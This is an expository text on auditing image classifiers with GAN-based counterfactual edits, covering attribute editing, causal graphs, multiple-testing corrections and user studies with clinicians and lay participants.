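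Five people rated each of eight properties of every face. The 520,000 ratings took about 10 hours to collect and cost roughly $6,200, at 1.2 cents each. Balakrishnan and colleagues labeled each face by its ratings rather than by the intended edit, so a face edited to look like a woman counted as a man if the raters saw a man. They then removed faces that looked fake, ambiguous or too young, which left 5,335 of the 8,000.

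They trained one classifier on CelebA and another on a more balanced collection of faces. On portraits of members of parliament from Scandinavia and Africa, both classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women, as three commercial systems had in an earlier study. On the transects, skin colour had a negligible effect on the errors, while gender, facial hair, make-up, hair length and age all affected them.

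Hair length could explain the disagreement. Among the members of parliament, almost no light-skinned women had short hair. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 20 percent of women with short hair and 5 percent of women with long hair, whatever their skin colour. If 60 percent of the dark-skinned women and 10 percent of the light-skinned women have short hair, the error rate is 14 percent for dark-skinned women and 6.5 percent for light-skinned women. Skin colour then appears to affect the classifier's accuracy, although the difference is due entirely to hair length.

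Balakrishnan and colleagues also used the ratings to correct for side effects. They fitted the formula

log-odds of an error = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where each x is 1 if the raters saw a certain feature, such as dark skin or a beard, and 0 otherwise. Each β then estimates the effect of one feature with the others held fixed. This does the same job as subtracting 0.06 for age in the earlier example, except that the ratings come from people.

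The correction works only for features that somebody rated. When Balakrishnan and colleagues edited dark-skinned men's faces to look like women's, the generator tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated. A gender classifier could use the earrings to classify these faces correctly, which would hide a real difficulty with dark-skinned women's faces. The finding that skin colour makes no difference is therefore less secure than the finding that hair length matters. Lengthening men's hair often added a beard, which probably explains why long hair did not lead to more errors on men.

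Even if skin colour has no effect of its own, the dark-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits were still misclassified more often. The transects suggest how to reduce such errors. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding more short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour to the training data. If the classifier needs those examples, adding photographs of dark-skinned women might do little.

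Testing many attributes also produces false positives. *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* (2025) tests five detectors of computer-generated faces on images with controlled attributes, which takes 250 comparisons. At a significance level of 1 percent, chance would produce about 2.5 false positives. The paper therefore applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Several attributes still show a significant bias in particular detectors after the correction. An auditor who tries every style channel makes thousands of comparisons and needs such a correction even more.

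### What a causal graph adds

In Balakrishnan and colleagues' formula, none of the x variables may represent something that the attribute under test influences, because holding it fixed would remove part of the effect. For example, age turns hair grey, so making a face older should also make its hair greyer, but making its hair greyer should not wrinkle its skin. The correct greying and the mistaken wrinkling both come from the link between age and grey hair, and attribute dependency would penalise both. A causal graph distinguishes them because its arrows run from each attribute to those it affects.

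ImageCFGen, the method of Dash and colleagues, combines such a graph with a GAN. An encoder turns a photograph and its attributes into a code z, which stores whatever the attributes leave out. The user then changes an attribute, and the method recalculates every attribute that depends on it in the graph. The generator then draws an image from z and the updated attributes.

The user supplies the graph, and the method uses data to estimate the equations that the arrows represent. Suppose greyness equals 0.5 times age plus a term u specific to each person. A person with age 1 and greyness 0.8 has u = 0.3. If we raise the age to 2 and keep u, greyness becomes 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 = 1.3. The edited face is older and has greyer hair, which is still greyer than is typical for the new age.

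An auditor who wants to know how a classifier would treat the same person at an older age should let the hair turn grey. To test whether the classifier responds to wrinkles, the auditor has to keep hair colour fixed, even though age affects it.

Dash and colleagues first tested the method on handwritten digits with a known causal graph, in which thicker strokes are also brighter. Thickness and brightness can be calculated directly from these images, so the test needs no classifier to measure them. The method's median error was 0.41 for thickness and 10.7 for brightness, compared with 0.25 and 12.5 for DeepSCM, an earlier method that combines a causal graph with a variational autoencoder.

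They then audited a CelebA classifier that labels faces as attractive or not attractive. They define its bias for an edit as

bias = p(0 → 1) − p(1 → 0)

where the first term is the share of all images that change from "not attractive" to "attractive", and the second is the share that change back the other way. For comparison, they also mirrored the images and made them brighter.

| Change to the reconstruction | Labels that changed | Share of changes towards "attractive" | Bias |
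|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.009 |
| More brightness | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |
| Fringe | 10.6% | 52.6% | 0.005 |

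Increasing brightness changed more labels than any other edit in the table, but almost equally in both directions, so its bias is close to zero. The flip rate alone would have made brightness look like the most important property. The pale-skin edit changed labels mostly towards "attractive". Adding it to the hair edit raised the bias by 0.14 for black hair, 0.12 for brown and 0.09 for blond. Brightening the picture alone has no such effect, so the classifier seems to respond to more than brightness.

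Dash and colleagues found no bias for necklaces. This null result is convincing only if necklaces appeared in the edited images. Wu and colleagues excluded necklaces from their study because too few of their generator's faces had them. Dash and colleagues used a different generator, but an auditor should still count the necklaces before concluding that a classifier ignores them.

The causal graph had little effect on this audit because it treats hair colour, pale skin and a fringe as separate causes of the picture. It matters more in a further analysis by Dash and colleagues, where youth affects grey hair. The results of such an analysis depend on how accurate the graph is, and two sets of equations can fit the same data but imply different counterfactuals. Dash and colleagues call their work an early prototype unsuitable for deployment.

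They also reduced the bias by retraining the classifier with a penalty on differences between its logits for a reconstruction and for the edited version. The bias for brown hair and pale skin fell from 0.154 to 0.012, and accuracy dropped only from 82.6 to 82.3 percent. But the test images came from the same generator as the retraining images, so the classifier may have learned to ignore only how that generator renders pale skin. Testing on images from another generator or on matched photographs would give stronger evidence.

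### Necessity and sufficiency

Subtracting flips in one direction from flips in the other can also hide an effect. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 faces "attractive" and 100 "not attractive", and an edit flips 45 faces in each direction. The bias is zero by Dash and colleagues' formula, even though the edit changed the label of 45 percent of the "not attractive" faces and only 5 percent of the "attractive" ones.

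Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, measure the effect of removing an attribute separately from the effect of adding it. The necessity of an attribute is the probability that a face with the attribute and a positive label would lose the label if the attribute were removed. Its sufficiency is the probability that a face with neither would gain the label if the attribute were added. If removing make-up from 100 faces labelled "attractive" causes 30 of them to lose the label, the necessity of make-up is 0.30. If youth or hair colour can also produce the label, make-up could be sufficient for many faces without being necessary for most.

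To make the edits, they trained a small network that takes a latent code and the desired attributes and returns a new code. Its loss combines the error in the requested attributes with the distance between the old and new codes. They used the network to edit six attributes in 200 StyleGAN2 faces and tested how an attractiveness classifier responded. Adding make-up or making the face younger was most likely to change the label from "not attractive" to "attractive". Among faces already labelled "attractive", adding baldness or a moustache was most likely to remove the label.

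Alipour and colleagues checked these scores on an interpretable model, a logistic regression that predicts attractiveness from a list of attribute scores. The results agreed with its coefficients. For example, baldness and moustaches had negative coefficients, and adding them often removed the "attractive" label. But the regression's only inputs are the attribute scores, which seem to come from the same classifier that guided the editing network's training. A side effect outside the list therefore could not change the regression's prediction, though it could change the prediction of a classifier that uses the whole image.

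The scores also rest on the assumption that the six attributes are independent, although the edits often change several at once. Alipour and colleagues present this as a sign of realism in one place and as a drawback in another. If the attributes are independent, it must be an error, because changing one should leave the others unchanged. A high score for "youth" may therefore be partly due to changes in make-up or hair.

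### Features that the generator leaves out

If the generator cannot produce the feature that a classifier uses, no edit will reveal it. Bau and colleagues (2019) studied such omissions in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, using a GAN trained on photographs of churches. They used a segmentation network to label each pixel in the training photographs and in generated images by object type. People, cars and fences were much rarer in the generated images. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* describes how they summarised the difference with a variant of FID that compares the means and covariances of these object statistics.

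Bau and colleagues also wanted to see what the generator drew in place of a missing object. A poor reconstruction of a photograph could mean that the generator can't draw the object, or only that the inversion failed to find the right code. They therefore inverted the generator layer by layer and then searched for values at an intermediate layer, which gives more freedom than searching for a single input code. The reconstructions still showed plausible scenes with the objects left out, rather than badly drawn.

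This failure is hard to notice because a clean picture of an empty square looks like a success, whereas an auditor who saw a blurred face in front of a church would know something was wrong. If a classifier separated tourist sites from ordinary churches by the people in front, every edit would leave its score nearly unchanged, and an auditor might conclude that nothing in the foreground matters. The StylEx generator failed in the same way when it was trained without the classifier and drew only healthy retinas.

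The three scores can help detect features that the generator fails to reproduce. If it removes people, for example, the classifier's output should shift between the photograph and the reconstruction, and it should shift more for photographs with people than for those without. Looking at the photographs with the largest shifts can therefore reveal a missing feature that nobody has named yet. This method fails if the inversion compensates by strengthening another cue. For named features, comparing how often they occur in photographs and reconstructions is more reliable.

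A generator may also be able to produce two features separately but not together. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that no tools yet exist to establish which combinations of attributes a generator can produce. Their StyleGAN2 produced mostly white faces when they sampled it at random. They used directions fitted to human ratings to reach other parts of the latent space, but this could not make up for anything missing from the training data.

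### Edits that act as adversarial examples

The opposite failure occurs when an edit changes the classifier's answer without meaningfully changing the picture. In *Looking in the mirror*, for example, training with a loss that kept the edited image close to the original in pixels led the generator to add invisible noise that flipped the classifier's answer. Replacing that loss with one that preserves relative distances between images addressed the problem.

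*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) distinguishes two ways a search through latent codes can end like this. The search may leave the region of codes that give realistic images and produce a distorted image that happens to flip the classifier's decision. Or it may stay within that region and reach a realistic image that the classifier gets wrong, which is the danger Bender and colleagues pointed out.

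The paper's remedy relies on a robust network, one trained to resist adversarial examples. The features of such a network respond mainly to changes that people can see. Let z₀, z₁, …, z_T be a path of latent codes from the original image to the edited one, and let hₖ be the robust network's features at layer k. The method makes the path as short and smooth as possible by lowering

E = ½ Σᵢ Σₖ (wₖ / δt) · ‖hₖ(G(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(G(zᵢ))‖²

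where wₖ corrects for the size of each layer and δt = 1/T. Squaring the differences favours even steps. Covering a distance of 1 in two steps of 0.5 gives a sum of 0.5, while steps of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.82.

An edit can have a low E and still be adversarial, since an invisible change hardly affects the robust features. The method therefore starts the edit from a real image of the target class, such as a photograph of a dog, and moves it toward the original. It first draws a path from the original to the real image and smooths it. It then lets the far end move, adding the target classifier's loss to E. At intervals, it finds the point on the path closest to the original that the classifier still assigns to the target class, and makes that the new end. Older methods start at the original and stop at the first place where the label changes.

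The paper compares this method with four earlier searches on animal photographs, using StyleGAN2. Its semantic margin is positive when an edited image lies among real images of the target class in a robust network's feature space, and negative otherwise. The robust FID uses features from a robust network instead of the usual Inception features.

| Search | Flip rate | Semantic margin | FID | Robust FID |
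|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE (Joshi and colleagues), with a distance penalty | 98% | −0.48 | 18.5 | 50.1 |
| Dombrowski and colleagues, no penalty | 92% | −0.14 | 23.5 | 46.7 |
| Steps adjusted to pixel distances | 96% | 0.03 | 12.9 | 37.8 |
| Steps adjusted to the classifier's features | 94% | 0.05 | 12.7 | 28.3 |
| Robust perceptual geodesics | 95% | 0.74 | 8.3 | 9.1 |

The search with the highest flip rate has the worst margin. All five methods look about equally good by flip rate alone, but a robust network doesn't seem to recognise most of the images from REVISE as the other animal. The comparison favours the new method because it optimises one robust network's features and is then judged partly by robust features. However, the paper measures distance with a second robust network that was not used in the search, and the new method's edits were still by far the closest to the originals.

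Steering every edit towards visible changes could also hide a real fault in the classifier. If a cat-or-dog classifier depends on a faint texture left by the camera, a search through robust features will find changes to ears and muzzles but miss the texture. An adversarial result is a true finding about the classifier even if nobody can read it as an explanation, so an auditor should record such results in a separate category instead of discarding them.

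A flip is probably adversarial if neither viewers nor scoring classifiers can find an attribute that changed, or if it fails Bender and colleagues' test with a retrained copy of the classifier. Denton and colleagues checked their smile classifier differently. They sampled new faces along straight lines between the codes of generated faces that it labelled "smiling", and it labelled 98 percent of the new faces "smiling" too. The result was the same for faces labelled "not smiling", so isolated errors seem to be rare in that latent space. But the lines between smiling faces don't run along the make-up direction, and a search that uses the classifier's gradient can find rare errors that random sampling misses. Denton and colleagues faced less of this risk because they fitted their directions to CelebA's labels and never used the smile classifier to choose them.

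## Naming discovered attributes and testing explanations on people

Suppose a search finds that raising one style channel adds 1.4 to an age classifier's logit for "old". The channel's number means nothing to a reader, so to explain the result, someone has to look at the edited faces and say what changed, and other people have to agree. If one viewer calls the change "glasses", another "darker eyes" and a third "looks tired", an auditor can't report that the classifier relies on glasses. Language models can also propose names, but people still have to check them against the images.

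### Whether people see the same change

Lang and colleagues ran two tests of this for *Explaining in Style*. In the first, each participant saw four short animations. The two on the left showed the same attribute changing. One of the two on the right also showed that attribute, the other showed a different one, and the participant had to pick the match. Random guessing would be right half the time. The test covered StylEx's top six channels for each classifier and, for comparison, six channels that the method of Wu and colleagues chose by label.

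| Classifier | Correct, StylEx channels | Correct, channels chosen by label |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 0.96 | 0.783 |
| Perceived age | 0.983 | 0.85 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.933 | 0.65 |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 0.916 | 0.91 |

On faces and animals, people recognised StylEx's attributes more reliably than those from channels chosen by label, but there was no real difference on leaves. Editing the channels chosen by label rarely changed the classifier's decisions, so the leaf result shows that people can easily recognise attributes the classifier hardly uses.

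Participants could pass this test without being able to name the attribute, for example by noticing only that something moved near the mouth. For the second test, Lang and colleagues showed a different group four animations of a single channel and asked them to describe the most prominent change in one to four words. The researchers used only the face and cat-or-dog classifiers, since most people can describe what they see in faces and pets.

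Everyone used the word "glasses" to describe one of the age classifier's channels. All but one of the StylEx channels had a word that appeared in every description, compared with fewer than half of the channels chosen by label. Only two of the StylEx channels had the same most common word.

People who use the same word may still have seen different changes: two people may both write "eyes" when one saw the pupils widen and the other saw the eyelids droop. The paper's main text also doesn't give the number of participants, and agreement among five people would be much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty. Neither test measured whether the participants understood the classifier any better afterwards.

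### A panel of experts for medical images

Lay people can't name changes in a retinal scan, so medical images need expert viewers. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, a preprint from 2023, sets out a procedure with four stages:

1. Train a classifier and check on unseen images that it predicts the condition well enough to be worth explaining.
2. Train StylEx on the same images.
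3. Select the style channels that most often shift the prediction by more than 0.15.
4. Show the edited images to a panel of clinicians, machine learning engineers and social scientists. A clinician suggests what changed, and the whole panel discusses why the change might help the classifier and which hypotheses to test.

The study covered eight tasks and three kinds of image. The classifiers used photographs of the outside of the eye to predict cataracts, low haemoglobin and poorly controlled blood sugar. They used photographs of the retina to predict sex, smoking and high blood pressure, and chest X-rays to predict whether the scan was abnormal and whether the patient was Black.

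Doctors can see cataracts in these photographs, so the cataract classifier served as a check on the method. StylEx found a channel that adds spokes running from the edge of the lens towards its centre, a known sign of one type of cataract. Adding these spokes raised the predicted probability of a cataract.

For low haemoglobin, StylEx found a channel that makes eyeliner thicker and denser, which raised the predicted probability of the condition. The same channel raised the predicted probability that the patient was female, and low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age. The panel concluded that the classifier had probably picked up a confounder, something that occurs together with the condition without being a sign of it. They added that anyone wanting to use such a classifier would first have to deal with this problem.

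A paler eyelid margin raised the predicted probability of high blood sugar. The panel suggested that the pallor could be a subtle sign of disease in the meibomian glands, which lie along the edge of the eyelid. Studies have found this disease more often in people with diabetes, so the link is plausible. But medication, irritants or make-up could also explain it. The preprint presents the link as a hypothesis for further research and warns against using pallor alone for screening.

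The classifier behind this hypothesis was also the weakest of the eight, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 70.2 percent. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen patient with high blood sugar above one without, so chance is 50 percent. The preprint sets a threshold of about 80 percent for a classifier worth explaining, and both this classifier and the smoking classifier, at 70.8 percent, fall well short of it. A weak classifier can still respond to a real sign of disease, but its performance gives less reason to think it has found one.

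A panel can also explain a result too easily. Another channel thickens the corneal arcus, a ring at the edge of the cornea that becomes more common with age. Thickening it lowered the predicted probability of high blood sugar, although blood sugar tends to rise with age. The panel pointed out that the photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain may be unusually healthy. This may well be right, but the panel thought of it after seeing the result. Comparing the patients who stayed with those who were referred would test this explanation.

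Even a simple description can be wrong. According to the preprint's abstract, the classifier tends to see underexposed chest X-rays as abnormal, but according to its results section, this happens with overexposed, darker ones. An engineer using the wrong description to correct the problem would adjust the images in the wrong direction.

In some animations, the expert panel could see that something changed but couldn't describe it clearly or explain why it might matter. The main text has no count of these cases. An audit should include these unnamed attributes, with their effect on the classifier and a note that nobody could name them, because listing only the named ones would make the classifier look easier to understand than it is.

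According to the preprint, the method also can't establish causes, partly because it doesn't check whether a supposed cause came before its effect. The method is meant for studying classifiers and datasets, not for explaining a result to an individual patient. StyleGAN can also perform poorly on ordinary photographs of skin conditions, where the background, lighting and camera angle vary widely.

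### Whether doctors find an explanation clear

An attribute that everyone can name may still not help people judge the classifier. Researchers have tested whether edited images are useful by asking people if an explanation is clear, having them predict the classifier's output, and checking whether they can detect a bias. An explanation can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

In the 2023 journal version of *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, Singla and colleagues asked 12 radiology residents to assess explanations of a classifier that detects enlarged hearts. For each of six chest X-rays, the residents made a diagnosis and then saw the classifier's decision, first with no explanation and then with each of three explanations in random order. The explanations were a heatmap, a video made with CycleGAN, which is a GAN that translates images from one class to another without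 using the classifier, and a video made with Singla and colleagues' own method. The video from their own method gradually changed the X-ray until the classifier's decision went from negative to positive.

The residents rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that they understood how the system had reached its assessment. The average was 3.14 with no explanation, 3.24 with CycleGAN, 3.31 with the heatmap and 3.72 with the new method. Only the difference between the new method and no explanation was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that the edited X-rays were clearer than a heatmap.

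The residents chose the new method as the most helpful explanation in 57 percent of responses. A table in the paper gives 24 percent, but the reported test statistic fits 57 percent much better. The residents found the CycleGAN images more realistic and more like the original patient, but some of those images were almost identical to the original and so explained nothing.

The residents' comments show that a rating of understanding can be weak evidence that someone understands a classifier. In 23 responses about decisions shown without an explanation, residents said that they understood because the decision was correct, or assumed that the system reasoned as they did. One wrote that it was probably "just measuring the width of the heart". The residents had no evidence of how the system reasoned, and a classifier that relied on the brightness of the X-ray could have given the same answer.

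*CheXplaining in Style* (2022) applied a method based on StylEx to chest X-rays and asked hospital radiologists whether the edits were clinically relevant. If a classifier relies on something clinically irrelevant, an accurate explanation should look irrelevant to radiologists, so a low rating may reflect a fault in the classifier rather than in the explanation.

Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, measured felt and actual understanding separately. They gave 64 non-experts counterfactual explanations of a two-class classifier. One group used fixed settings, a second had settings that the system varied at random, and a third could choose which features to weight or exclude. The groups did equally well on objective measures of understanding, but the group with fixed settings thought it understood most. The group with the most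 control reported the most mental effort and frustration. These participants adjusted a classifier's features rather than a GAN's latent code, but the result is a reason to test an interface with many sliders before assuming that it helps.

### Predicting the classifier's answer

Having people predict the classifier's output gives a more objective measure. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) did this in *GANterfactual* with a pneumonia classifier that was 91.7 percent accurate. They added a loss to CycleGAN that favors images that change the classifier's output, and compared the results with two kinds of heatmap: LIME, which highlights whole patches of the picture, and LRP, which works on single pixels.

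They recruited 122 people online and analysed the answers of 118, only eight of whom had experience in health care. Each person saw one type of explanation and 12 X-rays. A slider blended the original X-ray into the edited one or into the heatmap. Participants first gave their own diagnosis, then predicted the classifier's, and then saw the classifier's diagnosis. The classifier was right about six X-rays and wrong about six, so medical knowledge alone would not have helped much in predicting its diagnoses.

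People shown the edited X-rays predicted the classifier's answers much better than people shown LRP or LIME explanations, by 1.47 and 1.55 standard deviations respectively (0.8 counts as a large effect). They were also more satisfied with their explanations, by 0.70 and 0.64 standard deviations.

The task may have favoured the edited images, however. Moving the slider changed the X-ray towards the diagnosis the classifier had not given. If the lungs became clearer, the classifier's answer was probably "pneumonia", and if they became cloudier, it was probably "healthy". Since the edits flipped the classifier's answer on 94.7 percent of the test images, a participant who noticed this pattern could predict most answers without understanding anything else about the classifier. The feedback after each X-ray made the pattern easier to notice. Heatmaps don't reveal the answer in this way, because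 the same parts of the lung matter for both diagnoses. A fairer test would take the explanations away and ask participants to predict the classifier's answers on new X-rays.

The participants' written answers are better evidence. After the 12 predictions, Mertes and colleagues asked them what the classifier relies on. The correct answer was the cloudiness of the lungs. People who had seen the edited X-rays gave this answer more often than people who had seen heatmaps, by 0.85 standard deviations compared with LRP and 0.66 compared with LIME. Many of the people who had seen heatmaps named organs or regions instead, such as the abdomen or the spine.

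Participants shown LIME explanations trusted the classifier about as much as those shown edited images, although they were far worse at predicting its answers. It is also unclear whether greater trust was a good outcome, since half of the classifier's answers were wrong.

Mertes and colleagues expect edited images to help most when the classifier relies on texture, as it did in their study. They also note that their strong edits make the relevant feature obvious to lay people but might look exaggerated to an expert. Edited images did better than heatmaps, but the study had no group without an explanation, so it doesn't show whether either was better than no explanation.

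### Detecting a bias

For an audit, edited images must above all help people find out that a classifier relies on the wrong things. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audited five dermatology classifiers. A generative model changed images of skin lesions to alter each classifier's prediction, and dermatologists described the differences. The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), describes the task as distinguishing melanomas from lesions that resemble them, in both ordinary clinical photographs and dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument.

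The dermatologists found that the classifiers relied partly on patterns of pigment in the lesion, which doctors also use. But the edits also changed the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the picture, neither of which should decide whether a lesion is a melanoma. Developers can use these findings to decide what to investigate. The findings don't show how reliably experts find such faults, because nobody had a complete list of the classifiers' real biases to compare with the dermatologists' descriptions.

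*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier created with known biases so that the researchers could score people's answers. It sorted pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, which differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. In the training images, the animals' colour and the shape of their blocks were also related to the class. Because a program drew the pictures, the researchers could change one property at a time and measure the effect. Changing the legs flipped 41.7 percent of predictions, colour 7.1 percent and block shape 3.9 percent. Changing the background flipped 2.6 percent, but it moved the logit in no consistent direction, so they treated it as irrelevant.

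The edited images come from an invertible network instead of a GAN. The network turns an image into a code z from which it can recover the image exactly, so there is no inversion error. The classifier's logit is w·z + b, where w is a list of learned weights and b a constant. Adding αw to the code therefore raises the logit by α|w|², and running the network backwards gives the edited image.

The researchers compared these images with a very simple alternative, a grid of 50 unedited pictures sorted into five columns by the classifier's logit. A third group saw automatically discovered concepts, shown as highlighted regions in example pictures. The study had 240 participants, and the researchers analysed 192 after removing unsuitable responses. Each participant judged whether five attributes were relevant to the classifier, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

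| Attribute | Edited images | Sorted grid | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| All five | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

Overall, the edited images did not do significantly better than the grid, which needs no generator. They helped people find the colour bias, which was hard to spot in the grid because both animals came in many colours. But people who saw the edited images were more likely to wrongly think that the background mattered.

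This mistake came from a side effect of the edits. The background changed by only 0.045 on average, about a tenth as much as the animal's colour, but 21 participants noticed the change. Twelve of them concluded that the background was relevant, and the other nine thought the change was too slight to matter. Even small side effects can therefore mislead people, which is another reason to measure them before showing the images to anyone. Telling viewers how large each change is might also help.

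Some participants expected a relevant attribute to apply without exceptions. They reasoned that if colour mattered, all animals of one kind would have the same colour, and most of them missed the colour bias. Participants who thought in probabilities handled the exceptions better. Audit instructions should therefore explain that an attribute can influence a classifier's answer without determining it.

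Each of these edits changed the legs, block shape and colour together, so we can't infer from the study how well people would do with StylEx, which changes one attribute at a time. Separate edits might make a weak bias easier to see, since most people missed the planted gender bias when they viewed Singla and colleagues' mixed edits.

In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that participants would approve a classifier for use even when they knew it was biased. The researchers therefore asked participants which attributes were relevant instead of whether the classifier was fit for use.

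Sixt and colleagues estimate that comparing one new method with the sorted grid would cost about £1,400. Finding enough doctors is harder than recruiting lay people online, and tests with clinicians remain uncommon. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) proposes another way to edit medical images, but leaves testing whether the images are useful to clinicians who audit classifiers for future work.

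## Choosing between known and unknown attributes, and combining them

Auditors can edit a known attribute to test their suspicion that it affects a classifier's output. If they don't have a suspicion yet, they need to start by searching for unknown attributes that might affect it.

| | Editing a known attribute | Searching for unknown attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | From about 20 examples to a fully labelled training set | None for the attributes |
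| What it can find | Effects of attributes on the list | Effects of any change the generator can make and the search favours |
| Who supplies the name | The auditor, before the edit | A viewer or a language model, after the edit |
| Control over other attributes | Good for those that somebody has named and can measure | Poor until somebody has worked out what changed |
| Computing cost | A few edited images per photograph, once the editor is ready | Up to millions of edited images |
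| Typical failure | The attribute that matters is not on the list | The change has no clear name, mixes several attributes or looks important by chance |

A driving classifier with a planted bias shows why neither approach is enough alone. The classifier predicts from a dashboard photograph whether a car can turn right, and it was trained to answer "cannot" whenever there were vehicles in the left lane. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither people nor language models included the left lane when they listed possible explanations. In an earlier user study, 35 percent of participants missed the bias even after looking at edited images from an open search. The edits changed several things in the street scenes at once, so the relevant change was easy to overlook.

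### How many findings are due to chance

Suppose none of a generator's 6,048 style channels affects the classifier on average, and we test each one at the 5 percent level. Each has a 5 percent chance of looking significant, so we should expect 6,048 × 0.05 ≈ 302 false findings.

The largest effects can also be due to chance, because the search selects them for their size. Suppose a channel has no effect on average, but its effect varies between faces with a standard deviation of 0.8 logits. Its average over 250 faces then has a standard error of 0.8/√250 ≈ 0.05. If the channels are independent, the largest of 6,048 such averages will typically be about 0.19, nearly four standard errors above zero.

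The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold for each channel to 0.05/6,048, or about 0.000008. This would also reject many weak but real effects, so it is usually better to search one set of images, keep the ten best candidates, and test only those on fresh images. The threshold for each of the ten tests is then 0.05/10 = 0.005. If all ten candidates are useless, the chance that any of them passes is at most 5 percent.

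The channels have to be tested on new images. On the images used for the search, about 30 of the 6,048 useless channels would reach a p-value of 0.005 by chance, so the ten best would almost certainly pass.

The looser threshold also requires fewer images. If a channel raises the logit by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, we need about 53 images for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at a threshold of 0.005, compared with about 112 at 0.000008.

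A statistically significant effect can still be too small to matter. A generator can supply any number of images, and with about 3,200 of them, even an average change of 0.01 logits reaches the 0.005 threshold in this example. An auditor should therefore decide beforehand what size of effect is worth reporting. Fresh images also don't solve the problem of side effects, since a channel that adds wrinkles along with glasses will do so in both sets.

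### Describing an attribute in words

Some methods reduce the work of testing known attributes by letting the auditor describe them in words. They use CLIP, which turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that can be compared. StyleCLIP (2021) uses CLIP to find directions in StyleSpace. It changes each style channel in turn and records how the picture's embedding moves. To add glasses, it subtracts the embedding of "a face" from that of "a face with eyeglasses" and selects the channels that move picture embeddings in the same direction as this difference. It drops channels whose relevance to the text falls below a threshold.

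Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, turned this into a test for classifiers. The user types a list of attributes, and the method finds a direction dₖ for each. It then searches for strengths wₖ such that the combined edit

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

flips the classifier's answer. Two further losses preserve the structure of the picture and use CLIP to keep the classifier's own attribute unchanged, so a test of a glasses classifier can't simply add or remove glasses. To compare attributes, the method varies one at a time and averages the largest change in probability that it can produce.

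Luo and colleagues trained an age classifier on photographs in which nearly all the young people had a fringe and nearly all the older people did not. Their text-based method correctly identified the fringe as the attribute with the largest effect. AttGAN, which is trained with labels, did too, but it showed smaller effects for the other attributes, probably because its edits were cleaner. However, adding an attribute to the text-based method requires only another phrase, with no new labels or training.

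The results depend on the list of attributes. Adding "beard", "smiling" and "lipstick" to an initial list raised the flip rate for the same age classifier from 62 to 91 percent. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that users need to know which attributes are relevant, and that the method assumes CLIP is unbiased. CLIP was trained on general images and captions, so it may not recognize subtle signs in medical scans.

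### Limiting what a search may change

An auditor who can't name an attribute may still know where to look. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?*, use a face parser, a network that outlines the parts of a face, to restrict a search to one part, such as the mouth. For a small step α along a direction n, the change in the mouth's pixels is roughly

α² nᵀJᵀJn

where J holds the derivative of each mouth pixel with respect to each number in the code. They calculate the same quantity for the rest of the picture, keep only the directions that barely change it, and choose from these the ones that change the mouth most.

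Suppose a latent code has two numbers, and adding a step (n₁, n₂) to it changes the mouth by 2n₁ + n₂ and the rest of the face by n₁ − n₂. Among steps of length 1, (0.89, 0.45) changes the mouth the most, by 2.24, but it also changes the rest of the face by 0.45. The step (0.71, 0.71), also of length 1, still changes the mouth by 2.12 without changing the rest of the face.

A landmark detector, which locates points such as the corners of the eyes, can similarly separate shape from colour, so that the search can move the outline of the face while keeping the skin's appearance the same. Li, Wang and colleagues then follow the classifier's gradient within the permitted directions. An attractiveness classifier's score rose with larger, darker eyes, redder lips, lighter skin and a smaller mouth.

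The method needs only one or two images to find the directions, which it can usually reuse on other faces. But some edits also changed other parts of the face, especially edits defined by landmarks. The paper gives only examples of the classifier's responses, so the effects they suggest still need to be tested.

DiVE, the method by Rodríguez and colleagues, restricts the search without requiring the auditor to name any attributes. It avoids trivial edits by freezing the parts of the latent code that affect the classifier most. It also worked on images that its generator hadn't been trained on. In a test with printed letters, the generator was trained on one part of the alphabet and the classifier on other letters, and DiVE still found edits that exposed the classifier's planted dependence on the font.

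*Unsupervised Model Diagnosis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP to rule out trivial edits. It searches StyleSpace for edits that change the target classifier's answer while CLIP still assigns the picture to its original class. In a test on a gender classifier with a planted smile bias, the search removed the smile, but without the CLIP condition it changed the person's apparent gender. Unlike DiVE, this method does not assume that the label's own attribute has the strongest influence, but it fails if CLIP shares the classifier's bias.

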